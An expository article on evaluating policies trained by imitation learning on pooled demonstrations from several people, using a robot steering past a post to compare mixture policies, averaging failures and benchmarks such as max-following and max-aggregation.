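# Evaluating a model trained on mixed human demonstrations

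## Why many demonstrators leave no obvious standard

In imitation learning, a program learns how to act from records of someone else acting. Engineers use it to teach robots to handle objects and cars to follow roads, and a language model starts out in much the same way, by learning to predict text that people wrote. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a single, typically optimal expert as the conventional setting, and Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Imitating the Imperfect* that most methods assume demonstrators who are near-optimal or all alike.

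Real datasets often come from many demonstrators. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* that robot recordings come from operators of uneven experience. Fifty people collected the robot dataset DROID. HubEgo-100K, a set of head-camera videos meant for robot training, comes from 12,227 people who filmed themselves at work (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026, *HubEgo-100K*). Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a language model learns to mimic a group of people rather than one person. When dozens or thousands of demonstrators differ in skill or want different things, it is no longer clear what a good copy should match.

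### Five people, a robot and a post

Suppose five people each record ten runs of steering a small wheeled robot across a room with a post in the middle. Ana and Ben always pass the post on the left, while Chen and Dora always pass it on the right. Emil picks a side on impulse, turns late, and hits the post in four of his ten runs.

Each recorded run is a demonstration. It consists of a sequence of situations, each paired with the action the person took. Here, a situation is the robot's position, the direction it points and the position of the post, and an action is a steering angle. A policy gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Ana has a policy in this sense, although nobody could write it down, and so does the trained robot. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the situation, much as one trains an image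 classifier to predict labels.

*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early case in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator, producing about 90,000 logged events in total. A program turned the logs into decision trees, which then flew the plane. A run like this, in which the learned policy's own actions affect the situations it faces next, is called a rollout. Rollouts can go wrong even when the policy predicts people's actions well, because a small steering error can take the robot into a situation nobody demonstrated. Bain and Sammut warn that a cloned policy can fail entirely in such situations.

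To score a rollout one needs a reward. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects over one episode, and researchers usually compare its expected value over many episodes:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $T$ is the number of steps. If the robot earns 1 for crossing the room without touching the post and 0 otherwise, Ana's expected return is 1 and Emil's is 0.6. Demonstrations often come without a reward, so someone has to choose one.

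A researcher can check a policy without a reward or a robot by keeping some demonstrations out of training and measuring how well the policy predicts them. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, used a planning program to generate about 10,000 trajectories past obstacles and held out 15% of them. They split the data by whole trajectory. Splitting it by single steps would have put nearly identical neighbouring moments in both sets and made prediction look easier than it is. When the demonstrations come from several people, the researcher must also choose whether to hold out some of a person's runs, which tests predictions about someone already in the training data, or all of them, which tests predictions about someone new.

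### One expert sets the mark

If Ana had recorded all the runs, there would be little dispute about the standard. A perfect copy of her would predict her held-out runs as well as any policy could, and it would also match her return. Any gap between the robot's return and hers would show how much was lost in copying. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, call the single expert's return the natural benchmark for the learner to match or beat (an "oracle" is an expert the learner can consult). This benchmark works even if the expert is not optimal. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) scores a learned policy by how far it falls short of its demonstrator, so the score can be negative if the learner does better.

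When the other four people are included, these measures no longer agree. A policy that faithfully copies the whole group also copies Emil's collisions. A policy that always passes neatly on the left collects more reward but represents the group poorly, since half of the group's runs go right. Neither is obviously the better imitation. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that for several experts nobody had either a benchmark like the single expert's return or a principled way of beating one. They then proposed a benchmark equal, in each situation, to the value of the expert who would do best from there.

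### Skill, strategy and slips

*Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing et al., 2024) attributes differences between people's demonstrations to individual preferences, noise, levels of expertise and approaches to solving a problem. When judging a model, it helps to sort these into differences of skill, differences of strategy or preference, and random error, because each needs different treatment.

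Emil is simply a worse driver. If the aim is a robot that gets past the post, it makes sense to drop his bad runs or give them less weight. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone learning chess from a large archive of games, who should take the grandmasters seriously and might ignore the novices. Standard imitation algorithms treat all players alike, so they pick up the weaknesses of the poor ones. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites an earlier robot study in which removing the lowest-quality demonstrations from a mixed set significantly improved the trained policy.

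Skill is not one number per person, though. Someone may be good at washing dishes and hopeless at vacuuming. Beliaev and colleagues therefore give demonstrator $i$ a skill level $\rho_i(s)$, between 0 and 1, that varies with the situation. Where the number of possible actions is finite, they model that person's behaviour as

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

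where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $|A|$ the number of available actions. With five possible steering angles, one of them right, and a skill level of 0.5, a driver picks the right angle with probability 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. This is convenient and not very realistic. Emil does not choose angles at random; he turns late, every time.

Pan and colleagues allow for systematic faults. In their model, all demonstrators share one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy, and a person's skill is the probability that a given recorded move came from the optimal one. Because people in this model differ only in skill, it can explain the difference between Ana and Dora, who are equally good but pass the post on opposite sides, only by classing one of them as unskilled.

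Ana and Dora differ in strategy, and there is a good case for preserving that difference. Jia and colleagues built a benchmark around such differences. In one of its tasks, a robot arm has to reach a finish line past six obstacles. There are 24 successful routes, and the training set contains four demonstrations of each. Jia and colleagues define the goal of imitation learning as a policy whose action probabilities approximate those behind the human data. A policy that always took the same route would fall well short of that goal, even if it reached the line every time.

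Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that in many tasks it is enough to copy any one of the ways that work, rather than all of them. Whether one is enough depends mostly on what the policy is for. A delivery robot needs only one good route around a post, but if half of human drivers pass on the right, a simulation of them that always passes on the left misrepresents that half.

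Differences in preference are harder to handle than differences in strategy, because people with different preferences may not agree on what a good run is. *Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators* (da Silva, 2009) gives an early example of the problem. A couple teach a robot to drive their children to school, but one parent drives very aggressively and the other too passively, and nobody can say in advance which style is better. Both parents want fewer crashes and shorter rides, but they need not agree on how to trade one against the other, so no single return represents them both.

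Pooling both parents' data does not produce an obvious standard, because a policy that draws on each at random may switch styles in the middle of a manoeuvre. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) formalises this problem for experts who pursue different objectives. Imitation on the undivided pool can fail, even with infinite data, to find a policy near the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. But learning from each expert separately requires every expert to supply a dataset that grows in proportion to the number of possible situations.

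Random error is the remaining source. Ana means to steer 30 degrees to the left but steers 27 on one run and 33 on the next, perhaps because the joystick is stiff. No one wants a robot to reproduce these errors, so the remedy is to average them out. Bain and Sammut's flight logs contained many spurious actions, caused by inconsistency and by corrections after lapses of attention. Most of these seemed to disappear when the learning program pruned its decision trees, and the resulting rule flew very smoothly. Bain and Sammut call this the "clean-up effect", and it depends on the errors being independent. Abreu and colleagues note that people who know little about a topic often share the same misconceptions, which a majority vote does not remove. If all five drivers think the robot is narrower than it is, averaging their demonstrations preserves that error.

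Averaging also does harm when the demonstrations follow different strategies. A common form of behaviour cloning outputs a single action and minimises the squared error $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2$. The mean of the demonstrated actions minimises this error. Averaging Ana's 27 and 33 degrees gives 30, which is what she intended. But averaging 30 degrees left with 30 degrees right gives 0, so the policy with the lowest squared error drives at the post every time, though no demonstrator ever did so on purpose. Peng and colleagues describe a pair of detours whose average points into the obstacle, and Ke and colleagues describe the same crash with a racing driver who sometimes steers left and sometimes right.

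Labels showing which differences were skill, which were strategy and which were slips would help, but the data rarely includes them, and adding them afterwards is not easy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to pick up a spoon by the edge of its head. This grip may be unreliable for the robot because the spoon can slip. It could be a legitimate strategy or a low-quality demonstration, depending on who has to carry it out, and even human experts find such cases hard to classify.

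A deeper obstacle is that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour, so that the observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. They show that for any observed policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, since a planner can output $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Suppose Emil clips the post on every run. He may want to avoid it and steer badly, or he may want to hit it and steer well, and a complete record of his driving fits both explanations. Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives another explanation of the same behaviour that is about as complex.

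In practice an engineer gets past this by stipulating that hitting posts is bad. This assumption about what people value is reasonable, but it did not come from the demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. A good part of the standard is therefore set before anyone starts filtering.

### The candidate standards

Researchers have used or proposed quite different standards of comparison for a learned policy. For the returns in the table, an untouched crossing again earns a reward of 1, so the five people average (4 × 1 + 0.6)/5 = 0.92.

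| Reference standard | Question it answers | With the robot and the post |
|---|---|---|
| The population's distribution | Does the policy act as these people act, in the same proportions? | Do about half the runs pass on each side, with collisions as frequent as in the data? |
| The average demonstrator | Does it do at least as well as the people in the data do on average? | Is its return at least 0.92? |
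| The best demonstrator | Does it do at least as well as the best single person? | Is its return 1, like Ana's? |
| The best in each situation | Does it do as well as the group could by handing over to whoever does best from here? | Does it match a team that may swap drivers in mid-run? |
| Any correct result | Is the outcome acceptable, whoever might have produced it? | Did the robot cross without touching the post? |
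| A chosen group or person | Does it act as these particular people act? | Asked to drive like Dora, does it pass on the right? |
| Human judges | Do people who see the behaviour approve of it, or prefer it to another? | Which of two recorded crossings would an observer choose? |

These standards also require different information. Held-out demonstrations are enough to test a policy against the population's distribution. Comparing it with the average, the best demonstrator or the best in each situation requires a reward that everyone accepts, which da Silva's two parents do not have. Comparing it with a chosen person requires a record of who did what. Beliaev and colleagues assume that the learner has such a record and knows which player played which game, but not how good any of the players are.

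Judging a model by correct results requires some way to recognise a correct result, but it doesn't require the model to resemble its demonstrators. In the setting of *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), a question may have several correct answers, and any of them is acceptable. Human judges can work without a written reward. Da Silva proposed having the parents criticise the robot's trial drives, though they may disagree about those as well.

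## What policy a mixture of people defines

With enough data and a flexible enough model, behaviour cloning on several people's pooled demonstrations converges on one particular policy. In each state, that policy takes each action with the same frequency as the demonstrators did collectively.

Suppose demonstrator $j$ supplies a share $w_j$ of the runs and is in situation $s$ an average of $d_j(s)$ times per run. Each time, this person takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_j(a \mid s)$. A typical run in the pool therefore contains $\sum_j w_j\, d_j(s)\, \pi_j(a \mid s)$ records of someone taking $a$ in $s$. Dividing by the number of records of anyone being in $s$ gives the mixture policy:

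$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \sum_j P(j \mid s)\,\pi_j(a \mid s), \qquad P(j \mid s) = \frac{w_j\, d_j(s)}{\sum_k w_k\, d_k(s)}$$

Here $P(j \mid s)$ is the probability that a record made in situation $s$ came from person $j$. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula and notes that cloning the pooled data is enough to build this policy.

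The weights change from one situation to the next. Each of the five drivers from the previous section supplies a fifth of the runs, so at the start line each would normally have a weight of 1/5. But only Emil, who turns late, gets within a hand's breadth of the post while still heading for it. His weight there is 1, so the copy learns only from him in the situation where a better driver would help most.

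People who linger also count for more. Suppose the other four set off at once, while Emil sits at the start line for five steps and moves on the sixth. One run from each person then gives ten records at the start line. Six are Emil's, and five of those record waiting. The copy therefore waits with probability 0.5 at each step there, although four of the five people never wait.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use a simpler mixture that gives every expert the same weight on every input. Equal weights are correct if all experts face the same inputs and chance decides who answers each one, as when someone hands out exam questions at random. They are only an approximation when people's own actions lead them to different inputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for their own case, chess, where players are very unlikely to have covered the same positions after about move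 15.

### Why the average of two good turns is a crash

Whether training gets anywhere near $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ depends on what the model can output. Squared-error training yields only the mean of $\pi_{\text{mix}}$, which is how the robot came to drive at the post. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the error that remains into two parts, where $m$ is the strategy behind an action:

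$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s, m)\big]}_{\text{within a strategy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{m \mid s}(\mathbb{E}[a \mid s, m])\big]}_{\text{between strategies}}$$

Suppose Ana steers 30 degrees left and Dora 30 degrees right, each with a typical error of 3 degrees. The squared error within strategies is $3^2 = 9$ and the squared error between them is $30^2 = 900$, so driving straight at the post has an average squared error of 909. Always turning 30 degrees left has an error of 1,809, because it is about 60 degrees off whenever Dora was driving. A policy that reproduces both drivers' turns in the right proportions has the highest error, 1,818. Squared error on held-out data is therefore a bad test here as well as a bad training objective, because it gives the best score to the one policy that always crashes.

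A model that outputs a probability for every steering angle can avoid this. Log-loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so the best prediction has a peak on each side and almost no probability in the middle. The model must be able to represent two peaks, because a model restricted to a single bell curve will centre it on the mean again.

In an obstacle-avoidance test in *ZipDrift* (2026), a model that predicted the mean correction crashed in 42.9% of the cases where the robot could pass on either side. A model that drew several candidate corrections and kept the best crashed in 0.3%. Predicting a single value was also nearly safe when the training labels came from an expert who consistently took the better side, so the crashes came from mixing the labels.

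Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, built four navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes, and squared-error cloning failed completely on all four. It also scored 0% on a real surgical robot that had two ways to grasp a piece of tissue. Models that can represent several routes did better, but on the two 16-route tasks they succeeded in only 37–52% of runs despite covering nearly every route. On the surgical robot, one model that had collapsed onto a single grasp still succeeded 85% of the time. For task success, avoiding actions that fall between strategies seems to matter more than covering every strategy.

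It is less clear how often the problem arises in ordinary robot data. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared single-action models with models that output a distribution on 28 common benchmarks. With the same network architecture, the two kinds performed about equally well on most tasks. On Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, replacing a sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered success only from 97% to 95%. Datres and colleagues suggest this is because the demonstrations in several of these benchmarks contain, by their estimate, barely more than one strategy per situation. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle demonstrations from people who disagree.

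A model that can output a distribution doesn't necessarily output a good one. In Peng and colleagues' obstacle courses, models that predict one action per observation collided in 56–85% of trials. Two models designed to represent several alternatives also failed on most unfamiliar maps, though Peng and colleagues think more demonstrations might have improved their performance.

### An exact copy earns the average return

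If training succeeds and the copy is exactly $\pi_{\text{mix}}$, its return follows from a result by Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. They call a policy mixed if it is drawn from a list before the run starts, with probability $\lambda_j$ for the $j$-th, and then followed to the end. A dataset from many people arises in the same way, with one person in charge of each run and $\lambda_j = w_j$. Syed and colleagues proved that a memoryless policy, one that chooses actions based only on the current situation, can match the mixed policy's expected number of visits to every pair of situation and action. The policy they construct picks actions in proportion to the weighted visits, so it is the mixture policy above.

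The proof rests on a bookkeeping rule. Visits to a situation must equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Ana's visits obey this rule and so do Emil's, and since the rule involves only addition, a weighted average of their visits obeys it too. Syed and colleagues show that any set of visits obeying the rule belongs to the memoryless policy that chooses actions in those proportions. The return is just the reward for each pair times the number of visits to it, so

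$$V(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a) \sum_j w_j\, d_j(s)\, \pi_j(a \mid s) = \sum_j w_j\, V(\pi_j)$$

For the five drivers this comes to 0.92, with a collision in 8% of runs. We can check the visits at the start line, where a copy that waits with probability 0.5 spends two steps on average. The five drivers also average (4 × 1 + 6)/5 = 2 steps there.

Emil needs memory to count his five waits, but the policies Syed and colleagues combine have none. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) shows that a policy with memory also has a memoryless counterpart with the same visits, as long as those visits meet a mild technical condition. It also drops Syed and colleagues' restriction to finitely many situations and their discount on later steps.

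An average cannot exceed its largest member, so a model that copies the mixture exactly never beats the best demonstrator. To do better, the model must depart from the mixture, for example through the low-temperature sampling that Zhang and colleagues use.

The result needs three conditions, and real evaluations can easily break any of them.

- **The reward depends only on the current situation and action.** A passenger who dislikes being swung from one side to the other is judging the whole path, and two policies with identical visits can produce different paths.
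- **Time is part of the situation whenever it matters.** If every run ends after six steps, all five people have left the start line by then, but the copy is still sitting there in 1 run out of 64. Adding a clock to the situation fixes this. The copy then waits at the first step with probability 1/5, keeps waiting through the fifth, and always leaves on the sixth, just as the group does.
- **Who demonstrates is independent of the starting situation.** Suppose a chemist answers 90% of chemistry questions correctly and 50% of history questions, and a historian does the reverse. If the two share out all the questions at random, each scores 70% and so does the copy. If each answers only questions from their own field, the copy scores 90% on both subjects and beats either person on the full set.

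Zhang and colleagues leave the last possibility open, noting that their limit may not hold when the choice of expert varies with the input. The copy in this example has learned a sensible division of labour from whoever assigned the questions, but it has not learned to reason better than the historian.

### Two posts in a row

Suppose there is a second post behind the first, with enough room between them for the robot to return to the middle of the lane. Ana passes both posts on the left, Dora passes both on the right, and each supplies half of the runs. The situation in front of the second post is the same whichever side the robot passed the first on, so each driver has a weight of 1/2 there, as at the first post. The memoryless copy therefore goes left or right with equal probability at each post.

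| Path | Ana and Dora's runs | Memoryless copy | Copy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Left, right | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Right, left | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Right, right | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Log-loss per recorded path | – | 2 bits | 1 bit |

At each post, the memoryless copy predicts left with probability 0.5, and half of the recorded actions there go left, so the copy is perfect when checked one situation at a time. It also earns the same return as the drivers if the reward is for passing posts untouched. Yet half of its runs follow a path that nobody took. This shows up in the log-loss of whole paths. The copy gives each recorded path a probability of 1/4, for a log-loss of $-\log_2 (1/4) = 2$ bits, while a model that remembers the first turn gives it 1/2, for a log-loss of 1 bit. The remaining bit is the uncertainty about who is driving. With ten posts, the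 log-loss is 10 bits for the memoryless copy and 1 bit for the model that remembers, and only about 0.2% of the copy's runs follow a path that either driver would take.

Ghugare and colleagues prove the general point with a similar example, a small map on which two demonstrators' routes cross. The clone visits every place as often as the pool does, but it can travel between two places that no single demonstrator connected. They regard such recombination as useful, and in one of their tasks, two data-collecting policies each pick up a different key and the learner has to fetch both. A left-right path is harmless for a delivery robot, but it is an error in a simulation of how Ana and Dora drive. No test of single steps will find this error.

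Memory can restore the link between the two turns. So can predicting several actions at once, as many recent robot policies do. If one prediction covers both posts, the model chooses a side only once.

### Working out who is driving

A model with memory doesn't need names in its data to behave as if it knew who was driving. After a history $h$ of situations $s_i$ and actions $a_i$, the probability that person $j$ is at the wheel is

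$$P(j \mid h) \propto w_j \prod_i \pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)$$

provided that everyone starts from the same mix of situations and the world responds to everyone's actions in the same way. One left turn at the first post rules Dora out. With the full group it takes more evidence. If Emil always turns late and each of the others does so once in 20 runs, a single late turn raises the probability that Emil is driving from 1/5 to 5/6. A model that predicts the next action well has to make some such inference, at least implicitly.

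This calculation works when the past actions are the person's own, but in a rollout they are the model's. Sometimes the difference does no harm. For example, the model may pick left at the first post by chance and continue as Ana would, and over many runs it reproduces the two real paths in equal numbers. But if the model turns late because of a flaw in its training, and not because it is reproducing Emil's share of the data, the same calculation makes Emil the likely driver, and the model may drive the rest of the course as badly as he does.

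Worse errors arise when the demonstrators had information the model lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's record, but without the prize's location, picks a box at random. It then predicts the prize with certainty, because the chosen box always held one in its training data, although the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

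Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which carry no information about the hidden fact $\theta$. Only the observation $o$ that follows does. A model that also counts its own action as evidence multiplies the correct probabilities by an extra term:

$$\underbrace{P(\theta \mid a, o)}_{\text{action as evidence}} \;\propto\; P(a \mid \theta) \times \underbrace{P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o)}_{\text{action as intervention}}$$

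The extra term $P(a \mid \theta)$ can outweigh the evidence from the world. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When a copy counts its own plays as evidence, each play multiplies the odds that the chosen machine, rather than any given other, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss divides those odds by only 0.75/0.25 = 3, so playing a machine and losing doubles them. In two of the three runs shown for this method, the copy settled on a wrong machine. When the copy treated its plays as interventions, it found the right one in all three runs.

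Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to language models. People who write down a fact often know it, so for a model trained only to predict text, an earlier statement in a document is evidence that the statement is true. A statement the model wrote itself provides no such evidence. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the writer's knowledge and intentions clear, and large otherwise.

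A model should not always ignore its own actions, though. At the second post, a model that learns nothing from its first turn chooses a side at random again, and half of its paths are again ones that neither driver would take. It needs to remember the style it has adopted, which is different from a fact about the world. In *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) handle style by drawing a hidden variable before each rollout and keeping it fixed until the end. In a simulation of a humanoid robot walking in six directions, their cloned policy earned an average reward of 5,996 against the demonstrators' 6,207, while two earlier methods earned 1,334 and 2,286. To score a policy, they matched hidden values to directions so as to maximize total reward, so the test measures whether every style is available, not how often each one occurs.

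### Testing on recorded histories and in rollouts

In a test on recorded histories, the model predicts a person's next action from what that person has done so far. Those past actions are all human, so the model can legitimately infer the person's identity or hidden knowledge from them, and doing so improves its score. The test cannot show what happens when the model makes the same inferences from its own actions. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) makes the related point that held-out action error covers only the situations an expert gets into.

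More memory can even make rollouts worse. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that the expert could see and the learner could not. Cloned policies that saw the last five steps got less reward than those that saw only the present, even though the history holds clues to the target, because they tended to repeat whatever they had just done. Policies trained on situations from their own rollouts, with the expert supplying the right action for each, did not decline as sharply.

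The evaluator needs a real environment or a simulator that responds to what the model does. Recorded data cannot replace a rollout here, however much of it there is. Once the model turns left where the recorded driver turned right, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Ortega and colleagues explain that splicing in another run that began with a left turn does not solve the problem, because the person in that run may have known something different.

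An evaluator who records only success in rollouts can also miss differences between models. In 100 runs past the two posts, the memoryless copy and the copy with memory both succeed every time, but the memoryless copy switches sides between the posts in about 50 runs, and the copy with memory never does. To learn whether the model drives like Ana and Dora, the evaluator has to log the whole path.

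## Comparing returns with the average, the best and the combined demonstrators

After enough rollouts, an evaluator can estimate a policy's return and must decide what to compare it with. Suppose a copy of the five drivers earns 0.95. That beats the group's average of 0.92 but falls short of Ana, who earns 1. If demonstrator $j$ supplies a share $w_j$ of the runs, these two benchmarks are

$$V_{\text{avg}} = \sum_j w_j V(\pi_j), \qquad V_{\text{best}} = \max_j V(\pi_j)$$

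The demonstrators' average return is the natural baseline for testing how well a policy copies them, because a policy that exactly copied the pooled data would match it. A policy with a lower return has failed to learn some of the demonstrated behavior or made errors in its rollouts. To match the best demonstrator, a policy usually has to leave out some of what the others did.

The best demonstrator's return is easy to overestimate. Suppose five demonstrators would each succeed in 80% of their runs, and the evaluator has ten runs from each. The highest of the five observed success rates would average about 93% through luck alone. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would be better than all five but would still seem worse than the best one. The evaluator can remove this bias by using half of the runs to pick the best demonstrator and the other half to measure that person's success rate.

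### Handing over to whoever does best

A group can do better than its best member if its members are good at different things. Two benchmarks based on this idea use the value $V_j(s)$, the total reward that person $j$ would collect on average from situation $s$ to the end of the episode.

Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, set these benchmarks beside the best single demonstrator, which they consider too weak a standard because it ignores who does best where. Max-following acts, in each situation, as the person with the highest value there would act:

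$$\pi_{\text{follow}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{j(s)}(a \mid s), \qquad j(s) = \arg\max_j V_j(s)$$

Max-aggregation, which Cheng and colleagues chose as their benchmark, looks one step ahead. It takes the action with the best sum of immediate reward and highest value in the next situation $s'$:

$$\pi_{\text{agg}}(s) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\big] \Big), \qquad f(s) = \max_j V_j(s)$$

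Suppose a course has two junctions with one correct turn at each, and a run earns 1 only if both turns are correct. Finn always gets the first junction right and guesses at the second, so his return is 0.5. Gita gets the first right 60% of the time and the second every time, so hers is 0.6. Max-following follows Gita at the start, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and again at the second junction, so it earns 0.6, no more than Gita earns alone. Max-aggregation instead compares the turns. The correct first turn leads to a junction where Gita's value is 1, and the wrong one leads to certain failure, so it turns correctly both times and earns 1.

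Neither policy can do worse than any of the demonstrators. Suppose person $j$ has the highest value in the current situation, takes one step, and then hands over to whoever has the highest value in the next one. This is at least as good as carrying on alone, because $j$ is also a candidate for the next step:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_j}\big[r(s,a) + f(s')\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_j}\big[r(s,a) + V_j(s')\big] = V_j(s) = f(s)$$

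To extend this from one step to a whole episode, Cheng and colleagues use an identity that holds for any policy $\pi$ starting in $s_0$:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - f(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(r(s_t,a_t) + f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)\big)\right]$$

The $f$ terms cancel in pairs, and $f$ is zero after the episode ends, so only the rewards and $f(s_0)$ remain. By the one-step argument, every term in the sum is zero or more on average under max-following. Max-aggregation picks the action that makes each term as large as possible, so its terms are also zero or more. Both policies therefore earn at least $f(s_0)$, which is at least as much as any one demonstrator would earn from $s_0$.

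The number $f(s_0)$ is a much weaker benchmark than the policies built on $f$. On the course with two junctions, $f(s_0)$ is 0.6, which is Gita's own return, while max-aggregation earns 1. When a paper claims to match "the best in each situation", the reader has to check which benchmark it means.

Cheng and colleagues give an example in which switching between two equally poor demonstrators produces optimal behaviour. One always turns left, the other always turns right, and each earns 1/2. Switching between them once can earn 3/4, and switching twice earns the optimal 1. A learned policy that earned 0.6 here would beat the best demonstrator but still miss 40% of the available reward. Simpler ways of combining demonstrators do not find such solutions reliably. A fixed weighted mixture can be quite bad if even one member is bad. Multiplying the demonstrators' action probabilities fails when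 one always takes one action and the other always takes a different one, because the product is then zero for every action.

The best demonstrator earns at least as much as the average, and either combined policy earns at least as much as the best demonstrator, but neither combined policy is always better than the other. If one person is best everywhere, max-following copies that person, while max-aggregation may still improve on them. In another of Cheng and colleagues' examples, max-following does better. Going left leads to a state where the best single demonstrator would earn 0.7, and going right leads to one where the best would earn 0.75. Max-aggregation goes right and earns 0.75. Max-following goes left because the demonstrator with the highest value at the start does so, then switches demonstrators twice and earns the optimal reward. The value $f(s)$ assumes that one person acts from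 $s$ to the end, but both policies keep reconsidering who should act, so relying on $f(s)$ can lead either policy to a worse choice.

### Why recordings are seldom enough

To compute $V_j(s)$, the evaluator must know how well person $j$ would do from situation $s$, even if $j$ never gets into that situation. For example, Ana never comes within a hand's breadth of the post while heading for it, so her runs don't show how well she would recover from there. Max-following depends on that information to determine whether she should take over from Emil.

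Cheng and colleagues get this information by interaction. In their algorithm, MAMBA, the learner acts up to a random moment, a randomly chosen demonstrator finishes the episode, and the algorithm records the rewards and updates its estimate of that demonstrator's values. The algorithm does not need to observe the demonstrator's actions, but it needs demonstrators who are available to take over. This is easy to arrange when the demonstrators are programs, such as the partly trained neural networks in their simulations. Human demonstrators would have to stand by and repeatedly take over half-finished runs.

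In these simulations, adding strictly weaker demonstrators to the best one often helped the learner. In a double-pendulum task, the demonstrators' scores ranged from 2,440 to 4,244. The benefit shrank in more complex tasks, where more values had to be estimated from the same number of runs. Liu and colleagues use the runs more efficiently. Their algorithm picks the demonstrator whose estimated value plus a margin for uncertainty is highest, and the margin shrinks as that demonstrator completes more runs from the same situation. The algorithm outperformed MAMBA on a suite of simulated control tasks.

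Even then the benchmark is only an estimate. Since $f(s)$ is the largest of several values, all of them have to be accurate, and a policy that seems to beat the combined demonstrators may only have beaten a poor estimate of their performance. The method also needs a reward that everyone accepts, and da Silva's two parents don't agree on one.

### Assuming one good policy behind the data

When researchers have no rewards and nobody to consult, they can rely on an assumption instead. They commonly assume that the demonstrations are all imperfect versions of a single good policy, and then judge the model against that policy.

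Beliaev and colleagues built an influential early version in 2022, known as ILEED. To estimate the skill level $\rho_i(s)$, which sets how far a person follows the optimal policy rather than acting at random, they give each situation a list of numbers $\phi(s)$ for the skills it calls on and each person a list $\omega_i$ for how good that person is at each skill. They multiply the two lists item by item, add up the results, and squeeze the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

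$$\rho_i(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\langle \phi(s),\, \omega_i \rangle}}$$

Training adjusts the policy and the skill estimates together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A demonstrator who often departs from the policy being learned gets a lower skill estimate, so their actions influence the policy less. If every skill level is 1, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

The method works well when demonstrators have complementary strengths. In one test, three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three puzzles and acted almost at random in the other two. The best of them scored 0.44 on average, and the learned policy scored 0.70. When all three demonstrators were fully competent, the policy scored 0.89 against their 0.94, so looking for differences in skill lowered the score slightly when there were none. On recordings of six people using a robot arm to place a nut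 on a rod, the method averaged 66.4% success over seven selections of operators, against 61.6% for the strongest cloning method. With all six operators included, both reached 78.0%.

It may be impossible to tell from the data who is skilled. Suppose every demonstrator turns left 60% of the time. They may all be following the optimal policy exactly, or the optimal policy may turn left more often and they may all be following it carelessly. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method recovers the optimal policy uniquely only under further conditions, including that the true $\phi(s)$ is known.

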